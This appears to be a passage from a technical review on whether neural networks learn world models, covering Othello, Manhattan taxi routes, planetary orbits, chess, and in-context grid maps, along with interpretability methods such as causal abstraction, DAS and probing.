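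### A board and many local rules

A model that uses the board doesn't necessarily use it for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes could first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the model's provisional predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the predictions often matched at an earlier layer, and this became more common as the board filled up. An empty square is more likely to be legal late in the game, so a shortcut that ignores most of the discs may be good enough. Board edits still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of the game, which suggests that the model combines the board with shortcuts.

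Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules in individual neurons of the feed-forward layers. They trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the game. Each tree reached each prediction through at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 holds an opponent's disc. In layer 5, trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7.

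One neuron that Lin and colleagues had found earlier follows a rule of thumb about the left edge of the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is reasonable but can be wrong, because the move to A4 may have been legal only because of a different line, in which case the discs on B4 and C4 keep their colours. Other parts of the network then have to correct the record.

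To test whether the model uses these rules, Singh and colleagues chose a line of discs that makes a given square legal and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to that line. They compared positions where the square was legal because of that line with positions where it was legal because of another. They left out the middle of the board, where the method worked less well. On the remaining squares, the square's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their lines, but in most positions the model still gave the move a substantial probability without them, so it must have other ways of finding the move.

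Many of these rules take the state of particular squares as input, and the A4 neuron helps keep the board representation up to date, so the rules don't replace that representation. But they are evidence against the idea that the model has one compact procedure for flipping discs and another for finding legal moves, as a programmer would write them. A probe can read the board with 99% accuracy without showing whether the model uses compact procedures or many separate rules.

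### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one variable to a whole algorithm. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and matches each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a good description if changing a part of the network has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

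One hypothesis about a network that adds three numbers is that it adds the first two to get a subtotal, S, and then adds the third.

| | Input | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source run | 4, 5, 1 | 9 | 10 |

If the hypothesis is right, putting the source run's S into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. Neither input has 12 as its answer, so the network can't produce it by copying the source run's output. A rival algorithm adds the last two numbers first, giving a subtotal of 5 in the base run and 6 in the source run. Swapping that subtotal would give 1 + 6 = 7. Both algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary input, so comparing their outputs without an intervention can't tell them apart.

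The researcher still has to find S in the network. Suppose the network has two activations and stores S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the third number along (−0.8, 0.6). Its output is −0.2 times the first activation plus 1.4 times the second. The activations are then (−0.6, 4.2) in the base run and (4.6, 7.8) in the source run. Copying only the first activation from the source run into the base run gives an output of 4.96, which matches neither algorithm's prediction. Replacing the base run's component along (0.6, 0.8) with the source run's gives the activations (3, 9) and an output of 12, as the first algorithm predicts.

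Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps)

The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes a network built by hand to carry out a known algorithm. The algorithm is not apparent from the weights, and the network matches it only after a rotation like the one in the example. Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one, adjusting it until the network's outputs after a swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Learning the rotation makes the test much more flexible, but the search may find an edit that produces the right output for the wrong reason.

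### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x and computes three activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the middle activation plus the last one. Since the middle activation is always 0, the output comes entirely from the last one and equals x. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call the middle activation dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

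Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 5. Swapping the last activation changes (3, 0, 3) to (3, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Swapping instead along the direction halfway between the first two activations, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This edit is just as successful, but it doesn't change the last activation, which is the only one the network was using. It works because the two inputs differ in the first activation, and the edit adds half of that difference to the second, dormant activation.

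Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before saying whom John hands something to, the model predicts "Mary", partly by using the order in which the names appeared. They used DAS to find a direction for this order in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Swapping along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while swapping the entire layer increased the preference by 8%.

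They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect through the layer's output weights. This should make little difference to a direction the model uses, but the effect fell to 13.5%. In the same kind of check, the effect of a direction learned in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. So learned directions can be sound, and researchers can check them.

Wu, Geiger and others, several of whom had developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the definition of an illusion also rules out explanations anyone would want to accept, and that the examples from real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network gives the objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if one describes its three activations in a rotated coordinate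 system, the suspect direction becomes the one the network uses to compute its output. They reply that such a rotation in a real model would mix activations from separate components.

Asking how large the effect should be avoids some of this dispute. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare every learned swap with swapping the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that the effects of swapping parts of an activation that are at right angles to each other and together make up the whole add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. In the small network, swapping the last of the three activations raises the output by 2, swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) also raises it by 2, and swapping along the remaining direction, (0.71, −0.71, 0), lowers it by 2. The three effects add up to 2, the same as the effect of swapping the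 whole.

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training objective keeps favouring larger effects. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction learned this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect the network itself produces. An effect larger than that of the whole activation is better seen as a reason to check the method, though some studies had treated it as a sign of success.

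### When the mapping is too flexible

DAS normally learns a rotation, which is a linear mapping. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and models may well encode some variables non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

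- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that a flexible enough mapping can identify the inputs from the activations if every input produces a distinct activation. The mapping can then compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm's computation therefore happens in the mapping, and the network does little more than output the result.

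The last assumption excludes untrained networks from the theorem, but experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the problem extends to them. They gave small Pythia language models sentences like the one about Mary and John, and tried to match the models to an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, even though they can't do the task. On a different task, a small untrained network reached over 80%. Random features cause a similar problem for probes, but interventions were supposed to be a more demanding test.

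In practice, not every match succeeds. One algorithm tested, which just carries the first part of the input forward, stayed at about 50% with every mapping, probably because even the non-linear mapping wasn't powerful enough.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained Pythia model, and their IIA rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly, but it is hard to know when that is so. In the Othello model, a linear probe for black and white would have missed the board representation, which a linear probe could find with better labels. Even linear mappings sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may also supply part of the answer themselves.

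Another reply is to require that the mapping work on new kinds of input. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, the IIA was low. A mapping that captured how the model tracks order should have worked with new names. Testing on new inputs seems the better of the two safeguards because it doesn't require a guess about how the model encodes information. A mapping could still pass, though, if the new inputs are too similar to the old ones.

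The Othello edits hold up well against these objections, even those made with a non-linear probe. Researchers trained the probes to read the board, not to change the model's moves, so nothing in the training favoured edits with the right effect. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, trained their mappings on the same outputs they later scored. The Othello edits also worked on board positions that legal play cannot produce.

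### A definition of a world model

The Othello studies had called the model's representation of the board a world model without defining the term exactly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that experiments can test. Matsutani and colleagues condense it into two parts: some relevant property of the world can be recovered from the model's internal representations, and those representations causally contribute to its predictions.

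For the first part, let w be the state of the world and x(w) the data the network receives about it. Let z be the network's activations for that data, g a simple function such as a linear probe, and M(w) a simplified picture of the world. The picture is recoverable if

g(z) = M(w)

In the Othello model, w is the game, x(w) is the list of moves, and M(w) is the board. The second part says that some aspect of the output depends on this picture:

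a(output) = r(g(z))

Here a picks out the aspect of interest, such as which moves the model treats as legal, and r is a rule that depends only on the picture, such as the rules of Othello. The equation should still hold when someone edits z, and the interventions test whether it does. In practice, both equations hold only approximately.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the causal part as an additional property and add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the same picture of the world directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if none could recover it from the output. The Othello board meets the first condition because the colours of the discs aren't a linear function of the list of moves. They say more work is needed to show that Llama-2's map of the world meets it, because word co-occurrence statistics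 already contain a rough linear map. Barenholtz's results with static word vectors support this, though Llama-2's advantage over those vectors suggests that the model adds something beyond these statistics.

The definition allows for a network that combines a world model with other methods. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite the Othello model's shortcuts as an example, and say that in such cases the world model explains only part of the behaviour. Under the definition, good performance also doesn't prove that a network has a world model. A program could correctly predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, without having any model of the board.

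## Models that perform well on an incoherent picture of their domain

Anyone who reads the noughts-and-crosses program's code can see that it only looks things up in a table, but trained networks are harder to judge. A network that does well on ordinary tests may have learned the rules of its domain, or it may have learned shortcuts that agree with the rules on most inputs. Researchers use small domains such as a street grid, planetary orbits and chess to tell the two apart, because they know the rules and can check every output.

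### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers from scratch, each on a different set of turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. They made the routes from taxi records and a map of 4,580 intersections. Each route lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One set contains shortest routes, another contains "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the last contains random walks. TaxiGPT is the model trained on the random walks.

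All three models did well on ordinary tests. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal from start to finish, and the model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest route 97% of the time. The models' top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

A model that has learned nothing can also score well on choosing legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

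### Two tests on a five-junction map

Their own tests come from automata theory. An automaton is a list of states, with rules for which moves each state allows and where each move leads. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that two states are different only if some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. The sequence may have to be longer than one move.

An example town has five junctions and one-way streets. Junctions 1 and 2 are the bottom corners of a square, 3 and 4 are the top corners, and 5 is east of 4.

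| From junction | East leads to | North leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | no street | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | no street |
| 4 | 5 | no street |
| 5 | no street | no street |

A taxi at junction 1 can drive east and then north, or north and then east. Both routes end at junction 4, so a model with the right map should allow the same continuations after either. If it allows another turn east after one route but not after the other, it is treating one junction as two. This is the compression test. For any two routes s₁ and s₂ that reach the same state, it requires

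L(s₁) = L(s₂)

where L(s) is the set of continuations the model allows after s. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

The distinction test checks for the opposite mistake. The only legal turn at junctions 3 and 4 is east, so a model that confuses them will still get the next turn right. But a taxi can turn east twice from junction 3 and only once from junction 4, so "east, east" is the shortest continuation that separates the two. Recall is the share of these separating continuations that the model allows from the right junction and not from the other. Precision is the share of the continuations separating the junctions in the model that actually separate them. If a model allows "east, east" and "east, north" from junction 3 and neither from junction 4, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, because the first turn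 east leads to junction 4, where no street goes north.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two models trained on shortest routes do badly on every test except predicting the next turn. The random-walk model tells different places apart almost perfectly, but it fails the compression test half the time.

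Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The maps still contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. To test whether a few random slips could cause this, the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at the random-walk model's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. So the model's errors are not independent slips, though they could still have a common cause other than a bad map.

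### Detours

The researchers then tested what happens when a driver has to leave the planned route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn from which the taxi could still reach its destination. The replacement was either random or the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

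| Training routes | Replacement turn | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest | Least likely | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | Least likely | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Least likely | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

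For the models trained on shortest routes, replacing one turn in a hundred lowers the share of valid routes by 30 to 44 percentage points. The random-walk model performs well until the researchers override more than half of its turns. Some of this difference may come from the training data rather than from the quality of the models' maps, because taxis often head the wrong way in the random walks but never do in the shortest routes.

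### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the random-walk model and worked out why its routes suggest an inaccurate one. The model keeps a running estimate of its position based on the positions encoded at recent tokens. A separate two-dimensional "goal compass" encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed the compass, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

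They tested the position code by editing it. After the taxi's first move, they subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that leads to the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used random intersections instead.

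Illegal turns happen when the signal for the current intersection is weak or the noise from other intersections is strong. If the model mildly confuses two intersections, its move is usually still legal, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to be represented by similar directions. A worse confusion activates an intersection with different streets. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes but 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map, where they account for 57% of the illegal moves. The median trip distance was 32 moves in that test and 9 in training.

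Repeated forced detours create the same conditions by keeping the taxi far from its destination late in the trip. A single forced turn does no special damage to the position code. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the hardest detour test on 10,000 trips, 64% ended correctly, 11% stopped in the wrong place, and the rest included an illegal move.

Beckmann and colleagues also give a different explanation for the compression score. The test samples 30 continuations after one route and checks them after the other, and the pair fails if the model gives any turn a probability below 1%. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed, and in every pair they could decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. Continuations to the farthest destinations had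 a median length of 85 moves, so a typical pair there passes only if roughly 2,500 turns all reach 1%. For this model, a low compression score mostly reflects how hard the continuations are, and is poor evidence that the model treats one intersection as two.

To test whether the position signal was at fault, the researchers strengthened it by adding the direction for the true intersection after every move. The share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The edit prevented about two thirds of the illegal trips in the ordinary test but only about a quarter of the failures under detours. These results support the explanation, but the edit is not a practical fix because it requires the experimenters to know where the taxi is.

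The original conclusion does hold for the two models trained on shortest routes, even though they were very good at finding the shortest route. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. A probe for which intersection each street leads to was right 24% and 12% of the time, compared with 89% in the random-walk model. An ordinary probe would not have revealed the problem, because the one that Vafa and colleagues trained identified the current intersection with over 90% accuracy in both shortest-route models. Part of the gap may come from the stricter method Beckmann and colleagues used, which compares each activation with the average for every intersection.

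### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by describing its orbit as an ellipse, without knowing the underlying law. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

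Their test, the inductive-bias probe, does not read activations. It retrains the model on a small amount of data for a new task and examines how the model fills in the rest. In the five-junction town, one could label each junction 0 or 1 at random, retrain the model on a few labelled routes, and ask it for the labels of the others. A model that works with junctions should give "east, north" and "north, east" the same label, whatever the labels are. Repeating this with many random labellings gives two scores:

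respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = P(different answers | different states)

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets from simple functions of the state, retrained the transformer on each, and compared the results with those of a predictor that had the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

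They also retrained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the model's predictions, on five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from a simple method that had the true state, so the search itself works. Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But short formulas fitted to poor predictions would probably differ from sample to sample anyway, so the result is better evidence that the model has no law of force than that it has five.

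Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the model received its data. The orbit study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens' vectors start out random, so at first neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn the layout of space from scratch. In the released model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. In smaller experiments on waves, the error followed

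1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the bins thus takes about 2.2 times as much data to offset.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the past positions so that the models learned to tolerate their own small errors. When the models saw 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they saw only two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The longer history gave better predictions. A model that fits ellipses has a coherent picture of its domain, even though it would probably fail a test for Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their models use the force that the probes decode. They also simplified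 the original setup, and probing does not show whether their models would do better on new tasks.

The inductive-bias probe also has limits. When a transformer was trained on Othello games, its score for respecting state stayed about the same and its score for distinguishing state fell from 0.84 to 0.62. But its accuracy rose from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more discs, so it had learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture. Vafa and colleagues found that models tend to merge states that allow the same next moves, like junctions 3 and 4. TaxiGPT groups its intersections in a similar way and still has an accurate map, so this tendency alone does not show that a model lacks a map.

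### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use a test that needs no probability threshold. They call a model sound if it answers every legal sequence of moves with a legal move whenever one exists. A single illegal reply proves a model unsound, so they built opponents that play only legal moves and try to provoke such a reply. The strongest opponent picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

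The researchers trained 24 chess models on random games or on games by people and chess programs, using various training objectives. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but none of the 24 was sound. One model was trained on ten million random games to predict the next token. The most effective opponent led it into an illegal move in 97% of games, and an opponent that played random legal moves did so in 67%.

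A model trained in the same way on 16 million human games looked much safer when games began with openings from its training data, with the strongest attack succeeding in just under 40% of them. When games began with 60 random moves, 30 by each side, the attack succeeded in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on human games concentrates its probability on a few good moves, which are also legal, so it appears to follow the rules as long as the position is familiar.

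Many of the models also became very unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this to mean that the models do not use an abstract representation of the board. A simpler explanation may be that networks of this type learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never updates the vectors for places beyond the longest game.

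Another opponent tried to make a board probe as wrong as possible, on the theory that a model that has lost track of the board will make illegal moves. This was one of the weaker attacks. When it succeeded against models trained on large datasets, the illegal move was usually also illegal on the board the probe decoded, so the probe had the relevant squares right. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their models. However, their evidence comes from the last layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing its move. The Othello experiments edited the board at earlier layers, and a chess model could also use the board there, with only an unused copy remaining at the last layer.

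### The same picture from two networks

The taxi, orbit and chess models all make mistakes that reveal something is wrong, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs look identical. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows all of its outputs. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourite pictures from a set of 15, and the site mutated those favourites to produce the next set. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random starting weights, then trained it to reproduce the skull by the usual method of reducing its error step by step.

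Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures have left-right symmetry from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final image. Changing a single weight in the bred network may make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas in the trained network it distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other.

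Individual neurons could look disordered even in a well-organized network if it stores its features along other directions. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not treat neurons individually, and found the same contrast.

The comparison shows that perfect outputs do not guarantee well-organised internals, but the cause of the difference is less clear. In the bred skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull. When earlier researchers used the same evolutionary method with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced needlessly large networks, which suggests that aiming directly at a target is part of the problem. Training a network on one picture also does little to make it learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce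 a unified representation, but leave that experiment to others.

### From small models to large ones

The main objection to applying any of these results to large language models is that the taxi, orbit and chess models are small, with between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned from one kind of sequence. A large language model is trained on text about Newton's law and the rules of chess, and has to use the same knowledge in many different tasks, which may favour one shared mechanism over many separate ones. Even among the small models, the choice of training data made a very large difference.

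Kumar and colleagues point to signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. They say that the newer model may have unified its arithmetic, or may just have separate pieces that cover more cases. A few inconsistent answers from older models provide very little evidence of fracture, and GPT-4's answers can't show which explanation is right, so testing the hypothesis requires evidence from inside large models.

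The taxi paper provides somewhat better evidence. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to eight language models, which they gave statements about how three people were seated in three chairs. Two lists of statements that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further statements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the seating completely, but its compression score was 0.21, and the eight models' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. This shows that the mismatch between performance and consistency is not confined to small models trained on one task. But the compression test is as strict here as it was for taxis, and Beckmann and colleagues have shown that a model can fail it while representing the state correctly.

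The orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have known the law and failed to recognise that it applied. All the language models in these tests are now several generations old.

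Size alone does not seem to fix the problem. Beckmann and colleagues compared TaxiGPT with a much narrower network trained on random walks. The two scored about equally well on most measures of the internal map, but the narrower network made fewer illegal moves, and 96.7% of its trips were fully legal, compared with 91.5% for TaxiGPT. It did better because it lost track of its position about a third as often.

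## Correct inside, wrong in the answer

The taxi models trained on shortest routes found good routes with a poor map. Language models also fail in the opposite way, giving a wrong answer even when a researcher can read the information needed for the right one from their activations. TaxiGPT, for example, made illegal turns at intersections that a probe could identify. The clearest experiments on large language models use small made-up worlds that appear only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned them in training. The researchers also know exactly what the model should represent.

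### A map learned from a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbour at each step, and wrote down the words they passed. Llama-3.1-8B received only this list and had to continue it. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to neighbours of the last word.

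To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the list was long enough, the averages formed a recognisable grid. In another experiment, the words were arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. The old arrangement can remain alongside the new one. When the ring consisted of the days of the week in a jumbled order, the two directions of greatest variation still showed the days in their usual order, and the jumbled ring appeared in the next two.

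Because such plots can mislead, Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the grid have similar activations:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average activation for word i, A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all pairs. The energy also falls if all the activations move closer together, so *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy by the same sum without A(i, j), which counts every pair equally. The paper also uses distance correlation, which is the correlation between the distance separating two words' activations and the number of steps between the words on the grid.

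Suppose three words stand in a line, with "bird" between "apple" and "sand", and the model represents each with a single number.

| | apple | bird | sand | Energy | Energy as a share of the total | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.83 | −0.5 |

In the ordered case, the two pairs of neighbours contribute 1 + 1 = 2, and the energy is 4 because the sum counts each pair in both directions. In the scrambled case, they contribute 4 + 1 = 5, so the energy is 10. The total over all pairs is 12 in both cases.

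In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this lets it predict valid steps.

### Map or by-product

The order of events doesn't prove that the model uses the map, and *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activation. Induction heads find the words that followed earlier appearances of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. That prediction is always a valid step in the random walk, so a model can do well by copying earlier steps.

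Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. With 32 random heads off, accuracy stayed at about 0.85. The grid disappeared from the plot only when the previous-token heads were off. These heads mix each word with the one before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid, and such mixing can produce a grid on its own. In the post's demonstration, adding to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors produced a clear 4-by-4 grid in the plot. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, though, since previous-token heads work from the start of the list and the grid emerges only late.

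The blogger jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested the map by erasing it. Removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Removing the grid subspace and switching off the two strongest previous-token heads together lowered accuracy more than either edit alone. The grid directions therefore carry some of the information behind the predictions, although the copying mechanism could be using that information. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested a model on short walks over a 6-by-6 grid that had not appeared in the prompt, and found signs that the model does more than copy.

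### When the model needs the map for something else

A task that the model can't solve by copying is a better test of whether the map helps the model. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert for a given prompt if researchers can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response. They tested four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B, after confirming that all four generally form the map.

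Their first experiment changed only where the list of words appeared. In the prefilled condition, the list began the model's own reply, and the model continued directly from it. In the instruction condition, the list was in the user's message with a request for the next word, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even when the list was lengthened to 1,500 words. The map was about equally good in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the instruction condition.

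We would expect roughly this from a model that mostly copies. An induction circuit looks up the current token, which in the instruction condition is a formatting mark rather than the last word of the walk.

The second experiment, called adaptive world modelling, gave the models a walk followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid they were right about 40% of the time for rules of one and two steps, and most other results were worse.

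Even 40% is only 7 points above what a model could get by simple guessing. For the one-step rule, a model could pick any word that had appeared next to the given one and be right 33% of the time. The two-step rule allows only eight pairs on this grid, and no word is in more than one of them. Six example pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 words, so a model that avoids those words can guess among the other three and also be right 33% of the time.

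To test whether the rule was the difficulty, Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. So these models could work out the rule, but they couldn't apply it to a map they had inferred. This may be because the map was weaker where the models had to use it. In the activations, the words in the example pairs reflected the grid less well than the same words in the walk.

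"Inert" is still a little stronger than the evidence supports, because the researchers never altered the map to see whether the answers changed. Poor answers show that the map didn't help enough, but it may have had some effect.

The researchers also gave the task to four 2025 reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt described the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the scoring didn't check whether they had put the words in the right places. Without access to the models' activations, the researchers couldn't rule out that the errors came from the lack of an internal map. Written reasoning didn't reliably help. Cutting it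 short generally made Pro less accurate, but removing it sometimes made Flash much more accurate.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

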